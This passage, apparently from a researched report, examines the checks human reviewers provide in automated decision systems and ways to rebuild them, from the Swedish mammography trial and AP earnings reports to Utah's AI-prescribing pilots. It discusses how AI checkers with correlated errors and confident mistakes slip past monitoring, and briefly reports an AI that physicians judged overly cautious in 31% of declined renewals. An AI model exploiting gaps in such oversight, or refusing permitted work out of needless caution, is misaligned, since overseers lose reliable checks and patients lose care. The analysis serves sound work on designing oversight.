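In the same quarter, Meta adjusted its software for detecting violent content on Facebook, and the measured prevalence of that content fell by about a fifth, from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. Retraining the people who did the measuring changed a published figure by more than this improvement in enforcement did, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different platforms and subjects.

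Meta also announced that AI would help to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. There is a good case for this, because a model should apply much the same standard every quarter if Meta doesn't change it, which people evidently don't. It can also label far more samples, which reduces random error. Meta says only that AI will help, so people may still do some of the labelling.

The danger arises when similar models both remove posts and judge what is left. In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 views go to posts that break a rule. The removal software detects and removes the posts behind 80 of those views, which leaves 20. Human labellers who miss one in ten would find 18 of the 20, so the company would report a prevalence of about 0.18%.

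An AI labeller similar to the removal software would do much worse, because the remaining posts are the ones such software fails to recognise. If it recognised 4 of the 20, the company would report 0.04%, and the platform would seem more than four times cleaner only because the labeller had changed.

Correlated errors would also hide wrongful removals, because a model that checks its own removals will tend to agree with itself.

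Meta credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026. If AI had started helping with the measurement by then, as Meta planned, some of the fall could come from a change in labelling, like the earlier rise on Instagram. The fall may well be real, but the estimate would be more convincing if people had labelled the same sample separately.

The evidence that reviewers perform this function is strong because the companies themselves documented it, including during the 2020 staff shortages. No one has yet shown that measurement by AI has misled Meta or anyone else.

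Bainbridge raised a version of this problem in 1983. People are bad at watching for rare faults, so a plant needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. At Meta, the people who label samples have had that job.

### Explaining decisions and limiting their number

When a decision is wrong, the person affected needs someone who can explain and correct it. A caseworker can look up which document is missing, hear that the applicant sent it last month, and reopen the case. Families in Indiana often had no such person, and Meta's employees say some of its users don't either.

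An organization can also learn from corrections where its process goes wrong, provided that whoever is responsible for the errors hears about them. Eubanks points out that when an applicant in Indiana asked for a formal hearing, the state had to conduct and pay for it. IBM, which ran the process, therefore did not bear this cost of a wrongful denial. The fall in enrolment makes the evidence from Indiana fairly strong, although other changes contributed to the fall.

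Because reviewing takes time, reviewers also limit the number of cases an organization can process. If ten officers can each investigate 40 cases a week, their agency can't send out more than 400 investigated debts a week, however many mismatches its computer finds. Usually nobody intends this limit as a safeguard, and it can disappear when the checking does. In the clearest case, Australia's benefits department planned about 39 times as many reviews once officers no longer had to establish people's real earnings.

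A limit on volume protects people only if the organization can choose to handle fewer cases. Australia could have sent fewer debt letters, but Indiana could not stop families from applying. According to Eubanks, the recession, wider eligibility for food stamps and the floods of 2008 together more than doubled applications. Slow processing then created a backlog, which the call centres reduced partly by closing cases.

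### Keeping the skill to take over

If the software fails, somebody has to take over, and Bainbridge explains that this person may have lost the skill to do so through lack of practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner, and will usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

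Knowledge fades when people don't use it often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which somebody called in for an emergency can't do. The early automated plants could rely on staff who had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

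The equivalent for a benefit agency would be a software failure that forced staff to calculate payments by hand when nobody had done it for years. None of the cases in this report involves such a failure, so there is little direct evidence on whether editors, moderators or caseworkers lose their skills. Facebook's actions against posts about suicide recovered within months when its reviewers returned, but a few months may be too short for much skill to fade.

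### Why nobody had listed this work

Bainbridge blames the way engineers design automated systems. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever is too difficult to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Because those tasks weren't chosen deliberately, designers give little thought to what a person needs in order to do them.

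One of the leftover tasks is to watch the machine, and Bainbridge argues that people can't do it properly. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company uses a computer because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which a manager may still count as review.

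Managers also overlook work they can't easily see. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, 1999) argues that people always see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a worker's visible effort. For an editor, the obvious indicator is the number of stories published. That number leaves out the false stories the editor rejected, and the time spent rejecting them makes the editor look less productive.

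Nurses are one of Star and Strauss's main examples. Everyone on a hospital ward can see the nurses, but people take much of their work for granted, and hospitals routinely threw away nursing records after patients went home. They also describe how consultants looking for savings may see secretaries chatting and conclude that they aren't working, when the secretaries may be exchanging information that gets an unusual request dealt with quickly.

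Safety researchers distinguish between work as planned, which is the steps in a manual or flow chart, and work as done, which is what people actually do to get a result. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi and Engeström, 1998) introduces a set of studies of this difference, including one of telephone operators at the American company US West. Managers thought requests for a number always followed the same pattern, and the company designed a partly automated system around that assumption. But many callers did not know quite what to ask for, and the operators helped them work it out.

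Michael Muller, who led the study, and his colleagues redesigned the system to allow for this. The new version performed measurably better than the first prototype and saved working time. So learning what people actually do can benefit even a company that mainly wants to cut costs. The same collection includes a warning about eliminating intermediaries such as librarians and editors, written more than twenty years before Microsoft replaced MSN's editors.

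Successful prevention is especially easy to overlook. Cook argues that the people who run a hazardous system keep it safe through constant small adjustments, most of them an ordinary part of the job. They do this while also producing something, and outsiders mainly notice the production until there is an accident. A long period without accidents can therefore make the safety work look unnecessary.

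Cook also warns that a low accident rate encourages organizations to bring in new technology, which may replace frequent small failures with rare large ones. Instagram's faster account recovery system fits this description because it ended long waits but let attackers take over thousands of accounts.

Some functions, however, were lost even though the organizations had already identified them. Australian officials dropped a check that their own guidelines required. YouTube and Facebook predicted more mistakes before their moderators went home. A better list of what reviewers did would not have changed these decisions, although it might have helped at MSN or in Indiana.

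Making work visible has disadvantages too. More than 300 nurses and researchers helped develop a classification of nursing tasks in Iowa, partly to win recognition for work that hospital records left out. Star and Strauss point out that this visibility can bring closer surveillance and more paperwork, and that nurses wanted to keep some discretion. Recording that a nurse sat with a dying patient is different from specifying what the nurse should say. A detailed list of what moderators do could similarly become a set of quotas.

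### A reviewer kept to take the blame

Some reviewers stay in their jobs but can do almost none of this work. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology at that person's expense.

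One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission partly agreed. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

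Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to judging those mistakes apart from the decisions of managers and designers. This is an interpretation of a few well-known accidents, so it doesn't show how often people are blamed unfairly. It is still a reason to ask whether the person had the time, information and authority to prevent the error.

By that standard, the reporter at Ars Technica who published invented quotations was not in a crumple zone, because he could easily have checked them. Michigan's staff might have been in one if anyone had blamed them for accusations based on averaged wages, because they may have had no power to question that method. Microsoft's travel guide is harder to judge, because the company blamed "human error" without describing the review.

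An organization that dismisses a reviewer who could never have stopped an error may lose none of the functions in the table.

| Function | Main cases | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking output against common sense and context | YouTube's removals in 2020, MSN's garbled articles | Fairly strong, though YouTube also accepted lower accuracy |
| Deciding not to process an item | MSN's poll | Weak, because editors may never have had this task |
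| Seeking information the system lacks | Allegheny's family files, Robodebt's calls to employers | Strong |
| Noticing a shared cause and stopping the process | Allegheny's faulty scores, Robodebt | Weak, because staff missed the cause or could not stop the process |
| Supplying judgments for training and measurement | Meta's nudity figures, Facebook in 2020 | Strong for the reviewers' role, but harm from AI measurement is unproven |
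| Explaining and correcting decisions | Indiana's denials, Meta's appeals | Fairly strong for Indiana, weak for Meta |
| Limiting volume to what people can check | Robodebt | Strong, but from one case |
| Keeping the skill to take over | Industrial plants | Weak for editors, moderators and caseworkers |

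## When has reducing human review done no harm?

Most of the cases so far became public because something went wrong. If an organization cuts review and makes no more errors than before, journalists have nothing to report, so news stories make cutting review look more dangerous than it is. Organizations that measured their results with and without the reviewers provide better evidence.

The best example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the programme found more cancers than before. However, a radiologist still read every scan.

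### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, because one may notice a cancer that the other misses. At the Swedish clinic, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict. They could send a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. This takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

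Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading by two radiologists or to screening with Transpara, an AI system trained on mammograms. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before switching on the marks.

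About 92% of the women in the AI group therefore had one reader instead of two. The reading workload fell by slightly less than half because the riskiest scans still had two readers and the consensus meetings continued.

The results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

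| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is in effect the catch rate of the whole screening process:

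sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Screening therefore detected 338 of about 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of about 355 (73.8%) without it.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the upper end of this range was just inside their limit. A large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

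Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, which is not automatically good. The researchers assigned the women at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of these. Others would probably have been diagnosed after the follow-up ended if the women had been in the double-reading group. But some might never have made the women ill, and treating those would have done more harm than good.

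The types of cancer found mostly ease the concern that the additional cancers in the AI group were harmless. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive. The AI group had no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless.

False alarms barely changed, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups, partly because the radiologists often overruled the software. Transpara flagged about 1% of scans as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. In the earlier experiment with invented AI suggestions, radiologists were much more willing to follow bad advice.

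### What the Swedish trial didn't test

The trial does not show that the second radiologist was useless. Lång and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, second readers would have found about 23 more cancers in the AI group. Transpara's scores and marks seem to have more than made up for those missed cancers. Two radiologists with the same software might have found even more, but the trial had no such group.

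The researchers also took precautions in case single reading missed cancers. The screening programme had been finding about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could stop the trial if the AI group's rate was 3 or lower after 80,000 women had joined. The group's rate at that point was 6.1. The limit was lenient, since detection could have fallen by more than a third without reaching it, but the researchers also watched for a drop in recalls, let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone, and returned to double reading whenever the software failed to produce a score.

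All the reading took place at one clinic, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, so other clinics might get different results. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence of the software's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time. Among the radiologists who read scans in the trial, only the principal investigator knew how well the software was doing.

The next step is to let software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 scans. Spanish researchers have tested this step on 31,301 women. The software cleared about two-thirds of the scans by itself, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Two radiologists also read every scan for comparison, so no woman depended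 on the software alone. The AI process found about 15% more cancers but also recalled about 15% more women, so it didn't match the Swedish result on false alarms.

Another trial tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the trial's acceptable margin. Denmark's national programme also reported more cancers found, a third less reading and fewer false alarms with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The Swedish result is therefore probably not due to chance, although these studies used AI in different ways.

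### The Associated Press's earnings reports

The Associated Press (AP) removed human review more completely, but from work in which mistakes are usually less serious. In July 2014 the news agency began automating its short reports on companies' quarterly earnings with Wordsmith, a program that turns figures into sentences using fixed rules. AP journalists helped set those rules, such as how far a company's profit had to differ from forecasts before the report called the gap large. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research supplied the figures.

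AP tested the software for months before relying on it. Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, said that testing had revealed "a fair number of errors" and that AP and its suppliers had worked to stop them from recurring (White, *Automated earnings stories multiply*). When the first reports appeared, people were still checking all of them. Managing editor Lou Ferrara said at the time, "The tap isn't fully open yet" (Beaujon, *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*).

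For the first quarter, AP editors read every report before publication. After that, most reports were published without an editor reading them. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, AP kept people involved in the reports on about 300 major companies. Journalists always added their own reporting for 80 of these, and editors reviewed the reports on the other 220.

The Tow Center's *Potentials* reports that Ferrara said automation had cut the error rate from about 7% to about 1%, mostly by eliminating typing errors and transposed digits. A fall is plausible, because software doesn't make the copying mistakes that tired people make. But AP did not publish the counts behind these percentages, and Patterson declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures.

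The number of reports with errors may have risen even though the error rate fell, because AP went from roughly 300 earnings reports a quarter to more than 3,000. If Ferrara's percentages are right, about 21 of the old reports contained errors each quarter, compared with at least 30 of the new ones. AP's customers were probably still better off, because they got far more reports, including many on small local companies that AP had stopped covering.

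The best-known error came in July 2015, when Netflix announced its results just after splitting each of its shares into seven. AP reported that Netflix had earned 6 cents a share and missed a forecast of 32 cents. That forecast was for the old shares. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explains that analysts expected about 4 cents for each new share, so Netflix had beaten the forecast.

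The report also said that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year, although the value of an investor's holding had more than doubled. The same mistake explains this figure. If a share doubles in price and the company then splits it into seven, each new share costs two-sevenths of the original price, or 71% less.

AP blamed the data, which should have accounted for the split. Still, a business editor who read the report would very likely have questioned a 71% fall at a company that was doing so well. The software had no warning for unusual figures, though such a warning could have caught the error without an editor. AP corrected the report, but uncorrected copies stayed online at other news sites.

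People at AP also made a much less serious mistake about the split. An article by the reporter Michael Liedtke that week gave the wrong date for it, according to Liedtke's *Correction*.

Having an editor approve every report would not have guaranteed accuracy either. At the Los Angeles Times, a program called Quakebot drafted earthquake reports from official alerts, and a staff member had to approve each one. In May 2015 the US Geological Survey mistook signals from earthquakes in Japan and Alaska for three earthquakes in California. The newspaper published reports of all three. The Tow Center points out that the editor could have checked Twitter, where nobody was reporting an earthquake.

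AP's initial checking was probably more useful than an editor's routine approval, because each error it found led to a change in the software. A research project on the 2016 US election skipped initial checking. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* (2017) describes how the researchers automatically published 21,928 posts about election forecasts and corrected the software only when they or their readers noticed a mistake. They did not measure the error rate but expected it to be high, especially at first. Most errors came from faulty source data, as at AP.

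### When human discretion made decisions worse

In some cases, people were making the results worse. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a car lender whose underwriters might normally have decided whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. In their experiment, 140,000 applications were randomly assigned to either a person or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

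Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The difference came mainly from risky and complicated loans, where the underwriters' results got much worse and the algorithm's hardly changed. The later published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that the gap was wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, as they might if, for example, a bonus depended on how many loans they approved.

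The algorithm was better for the lender, but not necessarily for borrowers, because its loans also had higher interest rates. The lender's advantage might not last through a crisis. Khoei (2026) suggests that lenders keep human underwriters as protection against shocks that are missing from an algorithm's training data, and tests the idea using the Covid-19 pandemic.

Managers who overruled a hiring test also seem to have made worse decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The companies' 131 locations began using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, which mattered because the companies spent a lot on training and many workers soon left.

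Managers could still hire somebody with a low score over somebody with a higher one. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner. The exceptions should have turned out well if managers made them because they had noticed something the test missed. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

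This evidence is weaker than the loan experiment, because nobody assigned the exceptions at random. A manager might also have knowingly chosen a better worker who was likely to leave sooner. Both studies also leave some errors undetected, because a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer doesn't learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

### What the successes have in common

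The three cases where software took over some or all of the work differ from MSN and Robodebt in several ways.

| | Mammography | AP | Car loans | MSN | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Known earlier error rate | Yes | Claimed by AP | Yes | Not public | No |
| Comparison or test before relying on the change | Randomised trial | Months of tests, then a quarter of full checking | Randomised experiment | None known | A pilot, but the scheme went ahead despite alarming results |
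| People kept on risky cases | Yes | Yes, on major companies | No | Some editors stayed | No |
| Later events that reveal errors | Cancer diagnoses | Companies' published results | Defaults | Mostly complaints | Mostly complaints |

A narrow task is easier to test because future cases will mostly resemble past ones. A mammogram leads to one main decision, whether to recall the woman, while MSN's software had to choose among articles on every subject. But narrowness alone does not make it safe to reduce review. Robodebt's calculation was very narrow, and it was wrong for anyone whose income varied.

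Later events can expose an error even if nobody complains. A missed cancer is often diagnosed within a few years, and a bad loan often leads to missed payments. But when someone paid a Robodebt bill they didn't owe, the department recorded a successful recovery.

An organization that doesn't measure its error rate before cutting review can't tell whether the change did harm, so other organizations may have cut review harmlessly without knowing it. Measuring the earlier rate can also limit harm, because the organization can stop if the new rate is worse. The Swedish researchers were ready to do this, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years.

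The car loans are an exception to keeping people on risky cases, because people handled the risky loans worst. It makes more sense to keep people where tests show they improve the result, whether or not the stakes are highest there. Allegheny's call workers had family files that their tool was misreading, and AP's journalists could do more reporting on a major company. The underwriters may have had no comparable advantage over the algorithm.

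Meta says it compares its new moderation systems with its current methods before deploying them. But moderating content is a much broader task than reading mammograms, and no later event comparable to a cancer diagnosis will show which posts the systems wrongly deleted.

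## How can the lost checks be built back in?

If no later event will expose a system's mistakes, an organization has to look for them. It can do so with far fewer people than it once employed, as long as it chooses carefully where they look and lets them act on what they find. Several designs can restore some of the eight functions reviewers performed, but none restores all of them.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

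Large platforms already use routing, in which software decides most cases and sends those with low confidence scores to human reviewers. It can also send them every case of a particular kind. Ideally, the organization then compares the reviewers' decisions with the software's and adjusts the score required for the software to act alone.

As an invented example, suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. It has low confidence in 200 cases, which include 70 of the errors, and high confidence in the other 800, which include 30. If reviewers check only the low-confidence cases and catch 80% of the errors in them, they will stop 56 errors. The other 44 will get through, because the reviewers miss 14 and never see the remaining 30.

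That is a good result for reading a fifth of the cases. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of the errors in those cases than they would if they read everything. About one in three of the cases they read is wrong, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. Reviewers also have more time for each case, so they can phone an employer or open a file.

The weakness is that even perfect reviewers would not catch the 30 confident errors. People often estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and measuring how often it repeats its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 people on a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard questions, 50 times each. On the science questions, the full-size model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong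 in 48% of those cases.

GPT-4.1 is weak by today's standards and the questions were unusually difficult, so a current model doing ordinary work would make far fewer confident errors. But better models may still fail to detect when they are likely to be wrong, since the full-size GPT-4.1 was more consistent in the test than its smaller version but no more accurate.

Organizations can list cases that always go to a person, however confident the software is. In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne, but it must block or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Such a rule restores the decision, once made by reviewers, not to process an item. MSN could have used one to keep polls off stories about deaths.

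The rule still relies on the software to recognise the case. A patient can report being pregnant, but if the AI confidently mistakes severe acne for mild acne, the rule will not apply.

### Checking a random sample

Random audits can find errors in decisions the software rated as high-confidence. The organization picks decisions at random, including these, and has people check them thoroughly.

The sample can be small. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of picking 300 at random and finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An organization that finds no errors in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of decisions checked, or about 3% for a sample of 100.

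An audit of 300 items is enough whether the system makes 100,000 decisions or 100 million. This makes audits attractive to a platform that could never review every decision.

A sample of 300 posts gives little information about small groups. If 2% of the posts are in a particular language, the sample will contain about six of them. Finding no errors in those six is consistent with an error rate as high as 39% in that language. To learn as much about that language as about the whole platform, the auditors need 300 posts in it. For 50 languages, they need 15,000 posts. Reviewing that many is a lot of work, but it is a tiny number compared with the posts Meta removes.

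The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites a case where measuring errors separately for each language mattered. According to internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. An average over all languages could easily have hidden this.

Auditors have to sample the cases the software did not act on as well as those it did, or they will find only over-enforcement. They also miss some errors. If they recognise only 70% of the errors they see, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the true error rate below about 1.4%, not 1%.

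Audits mainly let an organization measure how often the AI is wrong again. If the auditors record why each decision was wrong, they may also notice that many errors have the same cause. But they usually find an error after it has taken effect, and if they check a sample of 300 decisions, they will correct it for very few of the people affected.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organization can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by hiding known errors among their ordinary cases. Suppose it plants 50 in a month and the reviewers catch 35, a catch rate of 70%. If they also caught 140 real errors that month, there were probably about 200 real errors in total, and they missed about 60.

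This estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, which would mean about 30 to 115 escaped errors. Planting more errors narrows the range but takes more of the reviewers' time.

Airports use planted errors to test the staff who screen luggage. Software inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray picture, then tells the screener it was a test. Besides measuring the catch rate, this gives screeners feedback and stops them from getting used to finding nothing. Those two effects could be just as useful to an editor whose AI drafts are nearly always right. But the evidence for planted errors comes mainly from experiments with images, so their value in editing or benefit work is uncertain.

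Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. For example, nobody in Allegheny County would have thought to plant scores based on false zeros. An organization also needs a reliable way to intercept any planted error that a reviewer approves, so that a made-up benefit debt never reaches a claimant.

### Utah's staged withdrawal

Staged withdrawal means reducing human review in steps, each depending on measured results. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine. The state exempts a company from particular rules for up to a year at a time, under conditions that regulators agree on in advance.

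Two Utah pilots follow the same pattern. Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions for acne, while an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Leib, 2026) describes the stages of the acne pilot. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) describes the stages of the Doctronic pilot, which came earlier.

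| | Acne pilot | Renewal pilot, as first drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | Two physicians approve every one for the first 100 patients | Physicians review every one for the first 250 patients |
| Review afterwards | A physician checks every case, at least weekly, for up to 500 patients | Physicians check every case for the next 1,000 patients |
| Sampling | 10% a month | 5–10% a month |

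ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes lighter review of the acne pilot than Leib does, with one physician reviewing at the first stage and a weekly sample reviewed at the last. The state's account agrees with Leib's. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and at least 10% are checked each month in the last.

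To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight.

The 95% requirement is less demanding than it sounds when there are only 100 patients. If each has one prescription and the true rate of physician agreement is 93%, the AI would still reach 95% by luck in about 29% of such tests. Similarly, if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%. Every prescription in the second stage is also reviewed, and 500 patients without such an event would lower that limit to 0.6%. That is probably low enough for skin creams, but it might not be for a riskier drug.

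### What the renewal pilot has found

The acne pilot is too new to judge, but Doctronic published results from the first five months of its prescription refill pilot in May 2026. At that point, a physician still had to authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

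In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting a recommendation as sound if either physician accepted it raises the figure to 97%. This count is generous because one approval outweighs one objection. But it also shows that the two physicians usually disagreed with each other in these cases, so complete agreement with the AI would be an unreasonable target. The acne pilot can directly measure how often physicians disagree, because two of them independently judge every early prescription.

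Another limitation of agreement is that the physicians judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about a new symptom, a physician reading its notes might not notice the omission. CNET's editors were in much the same position when they had only the AI's draft. Some audits should therefore include a call to the patient.

Doctronic employed the reviewing physicians, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review of the results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status update, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months and that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system.

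When the AI declined to renew a prescription on clinical grounds and passed it to a physician, the reviewers thought this was overly cautious in 31% of cases. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This might well help patients waiting for medicine they need. But the 91% was measured before any such adjustment, so physicians should return to checking every case after a significant change.

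Utah says its agreements with companies ensure that they gain nothing by sending fewer cases to people. That is hard to guarantee, since every case a physician reads costs the company money.

The state has already made one useful change to the pilot: each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 cases in total. Its list had 191 drugs, so that was little more than one case per drug on average, and hardly any evidence about the rarer ones. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

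Staged withdrawal can restore the limit on volume, because the company has to wait for physicians to check the early cases. But this limit disappears once the company reaches the sampling stage, and its software can change long after that. The final stage therefore needs conditions for returning to full review as well as a promise to keep sampling.

### Who can stop the system?

Utah requires a company to report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then has to stop acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The state can also end an agreement at any time, for any reason.

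To check every prescription, a company with only enough physicians to check a tenth of them would have to expand its review team about tenfold or issue far fewer prescriptions. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a dangerous fault, but it works only if patients can get their medicine elsewhere in the meantime. An agency that processed all its claims with software would create a backlog like Indiana's if it slowed down.

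People who notice a problem also need some power to act on it. Utah's pharmacists can send any AI-generated renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the company must label each one as AI-generated. This gives each renewal another reader, who sometimes knows the patient. The label might make pharmacists more careful, but it could also make them less careful, as an AI label seemed to do with the teachers in Greece.

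The power to refer one prescription is separate from the power to stop the system. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, saying it had learned about the partnership only after the system was live. The pilot continued. The state replied that it had thoroughly vetted the company's plan, and it later set up a joint working group with the board.

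The state may have been right, since nobody had reported serious harm. But the board's experience shows the risk of having to persuade someone before a system can be stopped. An organization could instead agree in advance on a number that triggers a pause, as the Swedish mammography researchers did. For example, if reviewers normally reject 3% of the software's decisions, the organization could stop it when they reject more than 8% in a week. A caseworker who saw the increase would not have to convince a manager that it was serious.

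Someone outside the company should also consider who pays for a mistake. Indiana paid for hearings about denials that IBM's process had caused. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This liability gives the company a reason to fix errors even when nobody orders it to.

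### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI could read every item for a fraction of what human reviewers cost, and it doesn't get bored. Doctronic, for example, proposed having a language model review all of its AI's conversations with patients.

How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger:

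share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors that each one misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 22% |
| 1 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second checker still catches about a quarter of the errors the first misses. But an organization that assumed the two checkers were independent would let through more than twice as many errors as it expected.

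Language models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

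The overlap in models' wrong answers is a problem for an organization hoping that one model will catch another's mistakes, whatever its cause. Some wrong answers are probably more tempting than others, and people might choose them too.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. This supports the worry about companies using AI to measure their own accuracy.

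Larger panels of AI judges help less than their size suggests. If every pair of judges has the same correlation between their errors, a panel is worth about this many independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

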